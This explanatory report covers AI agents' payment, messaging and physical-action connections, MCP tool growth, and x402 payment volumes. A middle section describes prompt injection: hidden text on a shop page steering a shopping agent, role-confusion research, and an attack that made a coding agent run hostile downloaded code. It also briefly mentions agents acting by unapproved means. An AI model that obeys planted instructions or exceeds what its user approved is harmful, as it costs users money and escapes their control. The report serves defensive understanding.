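# AI agents with wallets, messaging and physical reach: how fast they are growing and how they can be attacked

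## What agents, connections and attack surface are

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as write text. For example, an agent with a booking tool can buy a train ticket instead of just explaining how to book one. Developers now connect agents to many outside services, including payment wallets, email and chat accounts, and businesses that send a person or a machine to do a physical task. Each connection makes the agent more useful to its owner, but it may also give strangers a new way to influence the agent, or more to gain by doing so.

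The term "agent" is older than language models. In reinforcement learning, an agent is a function that repeatedly takes an observation and returns an action, according to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*. Trading bots and ad-buying platforms have also acted online for years without anyone approving each step. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) distinguishes these earlier programs from agents built on language models by how much the designers fixed beforehand. The earlier programs had a set objective and a tightly bounded range of actions, so an observer could mostly list in advance what they would do and how they might fail. An agent built on a language model chooses its tools and intermediate steps as it goes, so nobody can list in advance everything it might do or every way it might fail.

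### How one request runs

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a kettle under $40 and order it. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of every available tool and the user's message into one long text, called the prompt, and sends it to the model. A tool is a single function that the agent can call. This agent has three, which search the web, read a page and place an order.

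The model takes in the prompt and produces text. To search, it produces a tool call, a structured request containing the name of a tool and the values to use with it, such as the search tool and the words "kettle under $40". Other software then carries out the call, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains for the company's Claude models. That software may run on the user's computer, on a business's servers or with the model's provider.

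The harness runs the search, adds the results to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The model may then call a tool to read one of the pages and, a few rounds later, another to place the order. Bolin (2026) notes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent, that a single user message could set off hundreds of tool calls. The loop stops when the model produces a message with no tool call, such as a note that the kettle is on its way.

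That closing note is also only text. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the test is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. The harness and the tools therefore determine what an agent can do to the world much more than the model does. If the ordering tool refuses any order above $40, the limit holds whatever text the model produces. How often the agent stops to ask is also a setting. Stein (2026), in the UK AI Security Institute study *How are AI agents used?*, points out that the user of a coding agent can configure it to work through many steps on one prompt without changing its tools.

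### Wallets, messaging and physical dispatch

A connection is a standing link between an agent and an outside service, and it usually gives the agent several tools. An email connection might let the agent search, read, send and delete messages. Three kinds of connection matter most in this report because they give agents access to money, other people and the physical world.

A wallet connection lets the agent pay from an account that usually holds cryptocurrency. This is often a stablecoin, a token meant to keep the value of an ordinary currency such as the dollar. An agent comparing kettles might pay a few cents to read a paywalled product test. Stein singles out cryptocurrency transfers as a tool that lets an agent do immediate and irreversible financial damage, since no bank can reverse the payment.

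A messaging connection lets the agent read and send messages through its owner's email or chat account. If the kettle is late, the agent can write to the seller, read the reply and agree on a new delivery date.

Physical dispatch means an agent gets something done in the physical world by hiring a person, ordering a service or directing a machine. An everyday example is sending a courier to collect a faulty kettle. Stein's examples of agent tools include one for steering drones.

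An agent can spend money, send messages and act in the physical world without a dedicated connection for any of these. Stein separates narrow tools, such as one that only transfers a cryptocurrency, from general ones, such as control of a web browser. If the owner has logged that browser in to a shop, a mailbox and a delivery app, the agent can buy things, send email and arrange deliveries using the same buttons a person would. An inventory that lists only wallet tools would miss this agent.

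Most dedicated connections now follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) describes it as the standard method for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* compares it to a USB-C port, which connects many devices through one shape of plug. A service publishes an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents. The harness requests the server's list of tools, which includes each tool's name, a plain-language description and the expected inputs. It adds this list to the prompt beside the built-in tools. When the model calls one of the server's tools, the harness passes the call to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result.

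The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard leaves safety largely to the people who build on it. Under its specification, a person "should" always be able to refuse a tool call, and applications "should" ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. The binding rules use "must", so a product can comply without ever asking for confirmation. The version that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released in July makes asking easier, because a tool can now pause partway and request an answer from the user without holding a connection open. The database company Supabase plans to use this to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it. An agent's own protections may not cover its connections. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, but according to Bolin, tools from MCP servers run outside it and have to enforce their own limits,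 so anyone who adds a connection is trusting whoever wrote the server.

### Entry points, effects and paths

A system's *attack surface* is the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data, according to the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute. For an agent, it helps to split the attack surface into entry points and effects. An entry point is a channel through which an outsider's text or code can reach the agent. An effect is an action of the agent that can cause loss, such as a payment, a message or a hire.

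An attacker needs both an entry point and an effect to trigger. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses the older security terms "source", for a way to influence the system, and "sink", for a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. A path is a pairing of one entry point with one effect that it could trigger. For example, an agent that reads web pages and can pay has a path from web page to payment. Removing either the browser or the wallet closes that path, although a hostile page can still mislead an agent that has no wallet. One new connection can open several paths at once, because it can pair with more than one existing connection.

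Attackers can reach an agent through more entry points than a user might guess. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, sorts them by stage: the prompt, the documents an agent retrieves, its tools, its memory, other agents that send it messages, and the suppliers of its models and add-ons. Attacks through memory can be delayed, because an agent may store a planted line today and act on it weeks later, when the page it came from has gone. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds support tickets, images, audio, sensor readings and logs, and relates the entry points to the attacker's access. A member of the public can write a page that the agent will later read, while an employee may be able to edit the company documents it relies on.

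Some connections are both entry points and effects. A mailbox is an entry point because anyone who knows the address can put text in it, and an effect because the agent can send from it. A hired courier reports back in words or photographs, which the agent then reads. A wallet is mainly an effect, but an article the agent buys with it contains text written by a stranger.

### Why planted text works

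The most common way to use a path is prompt injection, which means planting text in something the agent reads to make it follow an outsider's instructions. In the kettle example, the agent opens a shop's page that contains, below the product description, an instruction for shopping assistants to prefer this seller whatever the price, perhaps in white letters on a white background. The harness adds the page to the prompt, which now contains this instruction as well as the user's request for a good kettle under $40. If the model follows the planted instruction, the user gets a worse deal and may never find out why.

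Ordinary software has a settled defence against this kind of confusion. In SQL injection, an attack dating from the 1990s, someone types a database command into a form field and a careless program runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data to the database separately, so the database never executes the data. A language model has no such separation. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model does not distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate prompt injection, and prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted assistant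 that a stranger can manipulate into using its powers.

Harnesses label the parts of a prompt. In OpenAI's system, each item has a role, and system and developer text take priority over user text. These labels have limited effect. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), put the same ordinary web text inside different role labels and used the results to build a measure of who a model internally registers as the speaker. When the label and the writing style disagreed, the measure followed the style. A model can therefore register a tool's output as the user's words, and give it the user's authority, if it sounds like the user, even when it is labelled as tool output.

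Model developers have nonetheless made progress. Willison (2026), a software developer who has blogged about the subject for years, reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 injection attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded against three recent Claude models running in the "auto mode" of Anthropic's coding agent. The result is strong evidence only for those scenarios in that product. Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on the same mode that he said worked 80% of the time. The agent ran hostile code from a file it had downloaded, without the model having to obey a planted instruction. A model that resisted every planted instruction would therefore still have an attack surface, so the definition of an entry point has to cover code as well as text.

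The planted text has changed too. OpenAI finds that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, which deceives people with plausible requests. It also finds that filters rarely catch the well-developed attacks, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie without the context. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service clerk who can grant refunds. The employer expects some callers to deceive the clerk, so the refund system limits how much any one clerk can give away.

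### Attacks, mistakes and misuse

A connected agent can do harm in three ways. An outsider can attack it. It can make mistakes on its own, such as misreading a price, ordering twelve kettles instead of one, or pursuing a task by means the user would never have approved. Its owner can also misuse it deliberately, for example by having it send a fraudulent offer to thousands of strangers.

Only attacks by outsiders involve attack surface in the strict sense, since an agent's own failures and misuse by its owner need no outsider and no entry point. All three risks grow with what the agent can do. An agent without a wallet cannot lose money to a thief or through its own arithmetic errors, and it cannot pay anyone on a criminal owner's behalf. Stein writes that the model determines how strong the tendency is toward mistakes and misalignment (pursuing something its user did not intend), while the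 available tools determine whether that tendency turns into a harmful action.

In practice, it helps to distinguish attacks, mistakes and misuse by owners because they need different remedies. A filter for planted instructions doesn't prevent mistakes such as the order for twelve kettles. A spending cap limits losses from both theft and mistakes, but it doesn't constrain owners, who can raise it. The services an agent connects to and the police have to deal with misuse by owners.

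### What there is to count

A rise in the number of agents, connections or attacks does not prove that either of the others has risen.

Agents are hard to count because people disagree about what qualifies. Tang and Saadé note that practitioners use the word "agent" for anything from systems that direct their own work to programs that follow predefined steps. Counting is also difficult because one person may run several agents, or install one and forget it.

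One agent may have no connections and another fifty, and a published tool may have no users. Stein could track how often people downloaded certain MCP servers, but not whether any agent then called their tools.

The number of attacks also depends on the attackers, who have their own reasons to act or wait. In *Understanding prompt injections* (November 2025), OpenAI wrote that it had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection on a significant scale, though it expected them to put time and money into it. Its agents could already browse and shop for users by then. Counts of attacks also mix attempts with successes, and neither number measures the money lost, which can range from nothing after a thousand failed attempts to everything in the wallet after one success.

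## Public agent tools and how fast they have grown

Developers publish many agent tools on code-sharing sites such as GitHub and in open directories, where anyone can count them. Stein's March 2026 study, the most detailed record of their growth, covers 177,436 tools offered through MCP between November 2024 and February 2026. Public tools can also be an early sign of what ordinary users will soon have. In December 2024, for example, someone posted an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar on GitHub. Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to its Claude app in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August.

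### How Stein counted

Stein gathered 73,338 candidate servers from GitHub and from Smithery, a directory of MCP servers. The GitHub search covered projects that mention "mcp server" and have at least one star, which users give to bookmark projects they like. Stein then removed duplicates, used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to filter out documentation and unrelated code, and kept only servers that clearly described their tools. This left 19,388 servers, with an average of nine tools each.

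The same model sorted every tool by its effect. Perception tools fetch information, such as the contents of a file. Reasoning tools work on information, as a calculator does. Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or making a payment. Most servers offer tools of more than one type.

To check the model's sorting, 14 people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools or servers without seeing its answers. They agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool perceives, reasons or acts. Errors at that rate matter little for a large shift across thousands of tools, but an error on one of the few servers that most people install could matter a lot.

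To estimate use, Stein took monthly download counts from npm and PyPI, the public stores from which JavaScript and Python programmers install code. Only 3,854 of the servers, about one in five, had download counts there.

### Doubling times

All three of Stein's main series grew very fast between January 2025 and February 2026.

| Measure | January 2025 | February 2026 | Growth | Average doubling time |
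|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tools | about 4,888 | about 177,000 | 36-fold | 2.5 months |
| Servers able to make payments | 47 | 1,578 | 34-fold | 2.6 months |
| Monthly downloads | 0.08 million | 14 million | 175-fold | 1.7 months |

Five doublings make a 32-fold increase, so a 36-fold increase in 13 months is slightly more than five doublings, or one about every two and a half months.

These averages start from a very low base, because MCP was only two months old in January 2025. Stein dated each tool by when its server was created, but took the list of tools from a description saved in October 2025 or February 2026. A tool added in September 2025 to a server created in January therefore counts as a January tool, which makes the early totals too high and growth look slower than it was. Servers deleted before Stein collected the data are missing, which has the opposite effect. The tool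 count is also cumulative, so it includes abandoned projects.

Payment servers grew at about the same pace as public tools in general, so these figures are not evidence that developers were rushing into payments in particular. The comparison is imperfect because the payment figure counts servers and the general figure counts tools. Servers built with AI help average about 12 tools, against 8 for the rest, and their share was rising, so the average number of tools per server probably rose too. If so, servers as a whole grew somewhat less than 36-fold, and payment servers became a slightly larger share of them.

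### From reading to acting

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. The increase came mainly from tools for particular programs at first, and later from tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer.

The change was mostly in which tools people installed, rather than which ones developers published. Only 36% of published tools are action tools. General-purpose servers, such as those for browser control, stayed at about a fifth of published servers, but their share of downloads rose from 41% to 50%. Of those downloads, 94% involved action tools.

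A few popular products dominate these shares, with 13 servers (the top 1%) accounting for 79% of the npm downloads. Stein also treats one installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, so a browser server with 20 tools counts 20 times as much as a server with one. The rise in action tools is probably real, but it may largely reflect the success of a few browser and computer-control products.

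Most of this activity is still software work. Software development and other IT tools make up 67% of published tools, and the servers that mainly offer them receive 90% of downloads. Business, finance and customer service tools make up 18% of published tools, but the servers that mainly offer them receive only 5% of downloads. The download data overrepresent programmers, who install servers from npm and PyPI more than other people do. On Smithery, whose figures also include servers that run remotely, IT tools account for about 80% of use.

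An agent's harness may be unable to identify which tools can take actions. MCP has optional labels that let developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) examined 2,766 tools from a random sample of servers and found that 59% had no such label. For those tools, a harness that asks for confirmation only before risky calls would have no label to show which calls are risky.

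### Payment tools and the Bank of England

Payment servers range from those that show old invoices to those that send money without further approval, and Stein's model graded each one on a scale. The lowest payment grade covers servers that only display information, and the next covers those that create a payment request for someone else to approve. Above them are servers that pay through a company such as Stripe or PayPal, followed by those that pay directly, usually in cryptocurrency. Stein finds a trend towards direct cryptocurrency payment.

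The total of 1,578 is uncertain. Stein's text describes these servers as able to execute payments, while the chart's caption describes them more loosely as having any payment tools. Six human checkers agreed with the model's grades 83% of the time, but agreement beyond chance was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Errors may also affect the growth rate. If the model wrongly labels a steady fraction of ordinary servers as payment servers, those errors increase with the number of servers, and the payment count would seem to keep pace with the total even if real payment servers did not.

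A shorter summary by Stein's institute gives slightly different figures of 46 payment servers in January 2025 and over 1,200 in January 2026, but the doubling time is almost the same, at about two and a half months.

Stein also reports that finance has more high-stakes action tools than the general pattern predicts. The stakes ratings come from a US survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people, money or their employer's reputation. The curve behind the prediction explains only about 3% of the variation between occupations, so the finding is weak evidence that finance is unusual.

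The payment count was part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities, and the wider tool monitoring is part of an ongoing collaboration between the AI Security Institute and the Bank of England. Regulators worry that agents could make more payments in cryptocurrency, with less oversight and fewer ways to undo a mistake. Stein also raises the possibility of an agent bank run, in which many agents withdraw their owners' deposits at once. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Bank told a parliamentary committee it was running simulations of AI risks to the financial system and studying with foreign counterparts how agents might affect trading.

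For regulators, the main advantage of counting public tools is speed. A server for a Coinbase cryptocurrency wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025, and an official version followed in April. By Stein's account, surveys of regulated companies had not yet picked up agent wallets about a year later. Surveys and AI companies' own records can show who uses a tool and for what, which a public count cannot. Stein therefore recommends that regulators use the count first to decide which companies to question. Only payment records can show how much money agents spend.

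### Messages, phone calls, robots and drones

Stein puts tools for contacting people, including by message and phone call, in one class and tools for controlling physical devices, such as robot arms and laboratory equipment, in another. Neither class drove the rise in action tools. Stein mentions drone navigation as one of the few high-stakes uses outside finance, along with medication management, tax filing and legal documents. Among servers that let agents take high-stakes actions and have users worldwide, the most used is one for Google Workspace, which can send email and change who has access to files.

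The breakdown by type of work also suggests that physical uses were rare. Stein found 59 servers for industrial and agricultural operations and 190 for transport and logistics, and each group received less than 1% of downloads. Many of these servers may only plan or report, since a logistics tool can work out a route without dispatching a vehicle.

*A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026), a later study of GitHub, found a similar pattern. It used software to group 28,325 MCP-related projects by topic in June 2026, and found 582 projects about email, 394 about cryptocurrency payments and 330 about travel booking. No group emerged for robots, phone calls or couriers. However, a group needed at least 200 projects, so the study could easily have missed a few dozen robot projects.

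A small number of servers can still reach many machines. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) describes a server that connects agents to robots running the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of robot software. It works with machines from robot dogs to industrial equipment, without changes to the robots' code. It counts as one server, however many robots people connect to it.

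### Tools written by AI

AI coding agents now help write many of the tools that other agents use. Stein checked each project's first month for signs of this help, such as a change signed by a coding agent or a coding agent's settings file. The share of new servers with at least one sign rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Anthropic's Claude Code accounted for 69% of the servers with such signs.

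The 62% counts every new server with at least one sign of a coding agent, even if a person wrote nearly all of it. The method misses code copied from a chatbot, which leaves no signature. Stein compared the results with Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, on 197 projects. Pangram judged that AI had written the descriptions of 85 of them, and Stein's method found signs of a coding agent in only 24 of those. Programmers may, however, write the code alone and ask a chatbot for the description. Some of the measured rise may also come from programmers moving from chatbots to coding agents that sign their work.

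If an agent can write a server from a short request, the number of tools can rise quickly without a similar rise in the number of people who want them. Stein worries that tools could multiply faster than people can oversee them. The public count could also become too low, because an agent that writes a tool for a single task has no reason to publish it. Stein expects monitoring of public tools to stop being useful if agents routinely write tools without publishing them.

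### What a download leaves out

Each download means that a person or an automatic process installed a server. Stein gives the example of a coding agent that adds a server on a new virtual machine. If a company sets up a new machine for every test, one programmer could generate hundreds of downloads a month. But the count leaves out all use of Claude's ready-made connectors. Stein concludes that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out, and relies on them for trends more than for totals. They are also a poor guide to how many agents people have installed.

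Package download counts miss a growing share of the servers in the official MCP registry, a public list, because nobody has to download a server that runs remotely. Afsar collected the registry's full contents on 14 July and 22 August 2026. In those 39 days, the share of servers available only remotely rose from 43% to 50%.

Many published servers do not work. Afsar tried to start a random sample of 400 that run on the user's own computer, once each, without repairs or credentials. Of these, 195 (49%) started and responded correctly, 53 needed credentials, and 150 failed. Some of the failures might have worked on a second try, so 49% is a minimum. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security study of servers open to the internet, found that 193 of 464 remote servers were unreachable about three days later. So an agent can use far fewer tools on a given day than developers have published.

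The published count excludes private tools, which may be more important than the public ones. A bank that connects an agent to its payment system has no reason to post the code on GitHub. Stein therefore treats the results as a lower limit on what agents can do. That is reasonable for the range of possible actions, but the count could still overstate the number of working public tools.

About half of the downloads are for general-purpose tools such as browser control, which can also pay, send messages and arrange deliveries, so the low figures for payments, messaging and physical tasks cover only tools built for those purposes. Stein suggests also tracking skills, which are packages of instructions that teach an agent a particular task, because they would show what people want a general-purpose tool to do.

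Claude made more than 1.2 billion tool calls a month through MCP in early 2026, according to ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから*, a report on a talk by the protocol's co-creator David Soria Parra. This figure measures use rather than downloads. It amounts to about 85 calls for every download that Stein recorded in February, although the two figures cover different sets of servers. There is no earlier figure from which to calculate a growth rate, and the total does not separate calls that only read data from calls that take actions.

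### Counts after February 2026

No later count is directly comparable with Stein's. Several suggest that growth continued, but they disagree about how fast.

The closest match is the GitHub study by Chidambaram and colleagues, which also dates projects from their creation. It covers 33,319 projects up to mid-June 2026, about half of them created that year. The total therefore doubled in about five and a half months, much more slowly than Stein's average of two and a half months. For most of 2025, developers created between 1,190 and 1,800 of these projects a month, before the number jumped to a peak of 4,026 in March 2026. It then fell, but the researchers think this is probably because the newest projects had not had time to attract the stars, contributors or changes that the study required. For the same reason, the true doubling time may be shorter than five and a half months.

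Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) report the largest later count, 1,328,233 tools, in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*. This is 7.5 times Stein's total, but much of the difference comes from the method. Tang and colleagues searched 17 directories, did not require stars, and extracted tools from source code, which reveals tools that a project's description leaves out. Security software companies have published other totals. Island found 475,865 tools in 33,563 versions of server software, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers*. Ox Security counted 15,465 servers in three registries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*. Comparing these totals by date would mostly measure differences in method.

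Tang and colleagues also put only 15% of tools in software development, against Stein's 67% for software and IT, but the two categories differ. Tang and colleagues count infrastructure, data, security and AI separately, while Stein's IT category would include many of those tools. The lower figure therefore does not show that agents have moved into other kinds of work. Tang and colleagues have no download figures, so they cannot test Stein's finding that software work dominates use.

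The official registry grew from 16,548 to 24,135 servers between Afsar's two visits, a pace that would double it in about 72 days. Afsar warns that two data points cannot establish a trend. The registry's records also begin only in September 2025, so some of the growth may come from older servers being added late. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* lists 78,140 servers on 5 December 2026, which would be more than three times the August figure, and nearly all of them come from this registry. The site describes its list as free of duplicates, but duplicates are a serious risk. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports that in August the registry held 72,606 records for only 21,643 servers, because each new version has its own record. The records also do not list a server's tools, so the registry alone cannot be used to extend Stein's count of tools.

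Later download figures have similar problems. AgentMarketIndex reports 99 million installations in 30 days, seven times Stein's figure for February, but its list includes packages such as "color-space", which many programs install for reasons unrelated to agents. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report that monthly downloads of the MCP software development kits, the libraries for building servers and the programs that connect to them, rose from over 90 million in November 2025 to over 700 million a year later, doubling about every four months. However, a program that uses these libraries may have no wallet, mailbox or robot connected to it.

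## x402 and how much agents pay

The best public records of what agents spend come from x402, a protocol that lets software pay for things on the web, almost always in the stablecoin USDC. The records contain roughly 200 million payments since May 2025. Most were for less than ten cents, and many moved money between wallets that seem to be linked. The payments that look like they came from agents total between about $150,000 and $1.9 million.

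### How an x402 payment works

Every reply from a web server includes a status code, such as 404 for a page that does not exist. In 1997 the engineers who wrote the web's rules reserved code 402 for "Payment Required". It went unused for decades because, as Visa notes, fixed card fees made very small payments uneconomic. Stripe's standard US rate is 2.9% plus 30 cents, according to *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), so the fee on a two-cent purchase would be about 15 times the price. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase revived the code in May 2025, using stablecoins instead of cards.

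Suppose the agent that is shopping for a kettle wants to read a product test that costs two cents.

1. The agent's software requests the article.
2. The seller's server replies with code 402, the price, the address to pay and the currency it accepts.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorization to pay that amount to that address, and the software sends the request again with the signature attached.
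4. A facilitator, a company that processes x402 payments, checks the signature and submits the transfer to a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The facilitator also pays the ledger's processing fee, known as gas.
5. The server sends the article.

The agent doesn't need an account with the seller. x402 also has no step for a person to review the payment, as Hodge (2026), of the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, points out in *Who’s Actually Paying?* A wallet can add one. For example, Base MCP, which connects agents to wallets on Coinbase's Base blockchain, asks the user to approve every payment, according to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*. Without such a step, any spending limit has to come from the wallet or the harness. Limits matter because the seller, who may be a stranger, sets both the price and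 the payment address.

Coinbase no longer runs x402 alone. It contributed the protocol to the x402 Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) opened in July with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe, Google and Amazon Web Services.

### AP2, ACP and MPP

Three other standards cover different parts of a purchase:

- **AP2** (Agent Payments Protocol) lets a user sign a "mandate" that sets what an agent may buy, when and for how much. Google developed it and in April 2026 gave it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, where members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group.
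- **ACP** (Agentic Commerce Protocol) lets a user buy from a merchant without leaving a conversation with an AI assistant. OpenAI and Stripe run it.
- **MPP** (Machine Payments Protocol) lets software open a session, make many small payments and settle them together at the end. Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo run it.

The standards can work together, and Google has built x402 into AP2. The standards are still changing. According to the FIDO Alliance, the latest version of AP2 supports purchases while the user is away, based on instructions the user approved earlier. OpenAI has withdrawn its pilot, according to a July briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026).

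Outsiders can see only some of this activity. An MPP session puts just two transactions on the blockchain, however many payments it contains, and card purchases made under AP2 or ACP do not appear there. MPP handled only about $25,000 in 115,000 transactions in the first few weeks after its launch in March 2026, according to Visa.

### How much of the traffic looks like agents

Hodge found 198.9 million x402 payments since May 2025 on the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains, totaling about $52.7 million, or about 26 cents per payment on average. Hodge then removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. This left $25.62 million of likely commerce, slightly less than half the total.

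Hodge used two tests to estimate how much of this came from agents. The permissive test counts a payer as a plausible agent if a facilitator submitted its payments and those payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. The strict test also requires that the payer kept up this pattern for months and either paid more than one seller or appears in ERC-8004, a public registry of agents.

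Agents account for 7.5% of the $25.62 million under the permissive test, or about $1.9 million, and 0.6% under the strict test, or about $0.15 million. Hodge also estimates that agents spend $5,000 to $11,000 a month. This estimate seems to refer to the strict test, whose total averages just under $10,000 a month over 16 months, while the permissive total averages about $120,000.

The true figure could lie outside this range. Hodge assumes that an agent tries different services and so pays different prices, while a script, a program that follows fixed steps, pays the same price repeatedly. But a research agent might buy every search from one service at one cent each, and both tests would class it as a script. Hodge acknowledges that many agents today could be like this. The tests also exclude an agent whose purchases average more than a dollar, such as one that mainly rents computing time.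 Conversely, a script that pays for a language model's answers by length would pay varying amounts and could be classed as an agent.

### Why agents and scripts look alike

The blockchain records who paid whom, how much and when, but not what kind of software signed the payment. A script that buys a weather report every hour leaves the same record as an agent that decides it needs one. Dune's *Agentic payments*, the guide to a dataset of blockchain payments, labels those payments "agentic" because they went through x402 or MPP, whether or not an agent made them.

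Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues that even a simple script may count as a financial agent if it can move money, because the power to make transactions is what creates financial consequences. For prompt injection, though, the distinction matters because planted text can cause an agent's language model to pay someone, and the weather script has no language model. Counting scripts as agents therefore exaggerates how many wallets are open to this attack, although a thief could still steal a script's wallet keys.

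The time of day when wallets pay is partial evidence of whether people are prompting the purchases. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers x402 payments on Base between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. Wallets that paid advertised services were typically much busier at some hours than others, as they would be if people were prompting the purchases. Wallets in provably artificial schemes paid at an almost constant rate around the clock. But an agent working on a schedule would also pay at a constant rate, and a script that runs whenever someone clicks a button would follow human hours.

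### Artificial trading

Ling and colleagues also traced where the money behind each payment came from and where it went next. Of 136.7 million payments on Base, 21% were fictitious, meaning a wallet paid itself or the money circulated within a closed group of wallets. Another 64% were between linked wallets, usually with a common source of funds, but some money left the group. The remaining 15% went to recipients with no known link to the payer.

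The 64% is not all fraud. A company that runs agents for its customers may fund all their wallets from one account, and payments among those wallets could reflect real work. Ling and colleagues compare these payments to a payment company's internal bookkeeping, which isn't evidence of new customers either.

In November 2025, three wallets made 27 million fictitious payments to themselves, then all stopped within the same two seconds. In one set of linked payments, an operator's 337 wallets paid the operator's own address 31.6 million times, and 98% of the money then went back to the wallet that had supplied it, for a net cost of $6,917.

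Payments like these cost almost nothing because facilitators paid the gas fees. They could also bring rewards, because public rankings list services by number of payments and some cryptocurrency projects use high traffic to promote their tokens. The largest facilitator began charging a fee per payment on 1 January 2026, and traffic then had its largest sustained fall. Some big operators wound down in the same month, so the fee may not be the only cause.

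Ling and colleagues estimate that independent payments on Base total between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure includes only what unlinked payers demonstrably spent at advertised services, while the higher one includes every payment not provably fictitious. The lower figure is close to Hodge's strict estimate, but probably by coincidence, because Ling and colleagues count money from any unlinked buyer, including scripts, while Hodge counts only payers that behave like agents.

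Even a close look at payment records may not show whether the activity is genuine. Four Pillars, a cryptocurrency research firm, investigated a surge on Polygon in January 2026. Thirty new wallets made 92% of about 2.1 million payments in two weeks, nearly all of exactly one cent to the same address, which collects payments for data that agents gather from X and similar sites. Activity collapsed around 1 February. Four Pillars could not tell whether the surge was a large trial of real agents or an attempt to inflate the figures. The analytics company Artemis, which filters out artificial trading, seems to have counted most of these payments as real, although its filter rejected 64% of all x402 payments on an average day that winter.

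### Why the totals disagree

In *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, Levine, a partner at the investment firm a16z crypto, compares three totals for x402 payments over the same 30 days. Bloomberg reported $24 million, citing x402's own website. Blockchain data from the analytics company Allium showed roughly $3 million, and Artemis's filter reduced the total to $1.6 million.

Levine does not explain the gap between $24 million and $3 million, but totals can differ even more depending on which transfers are counted as x402 payments. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other USDC transfer made with a signed authorization. Ling and colleagues counted only transfers submitted by known x402 facilitators. Counting every authorized transfer on Base would have raised their total from $44 million to $772 million,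 but the number of payments by less than 3%.

Totals for longer periods also differ. The most recent are from an October 2026 report by the blockchain analytics company Chainalysis, which FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) describes in detail.

| Source | Period | Blockchains | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | Base, Solana, Polygon | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
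| Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026 | Base | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| FintecDaily, from Chainalysis | to September 2026 | Base, Solana and others | over 165 million | over $50 million | 30 cents |
| Visa, from Artemis | May 2025 to April 2026 | mostly Base, Solana, Polygon | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |

Totals depend on the period they cover because traffic was so uneven. Of the 136.7 million payments that Ling and colleagues found, 107 million were made in November and December 2025, so those two months make up most of any total that includes them. The choice of blockchain affects the number of payments more than their value. Including Solana would add 49.5 million payments to their count, but only $9 million to the value.

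Filtering explains much of Visa's low total value, since Visa says its figures exclude identified artificial trading and tests. Its count of 109.6 million payments is harder to explain. Artemis's filtered monthly count peaked at 4.85 million, according to CryptoSlate, and twelve months at that peak would total only 58 million, about half of Visa's count. Visa may have combined a filtered value with a largely unfiltered count, which would make the average payment look too small.

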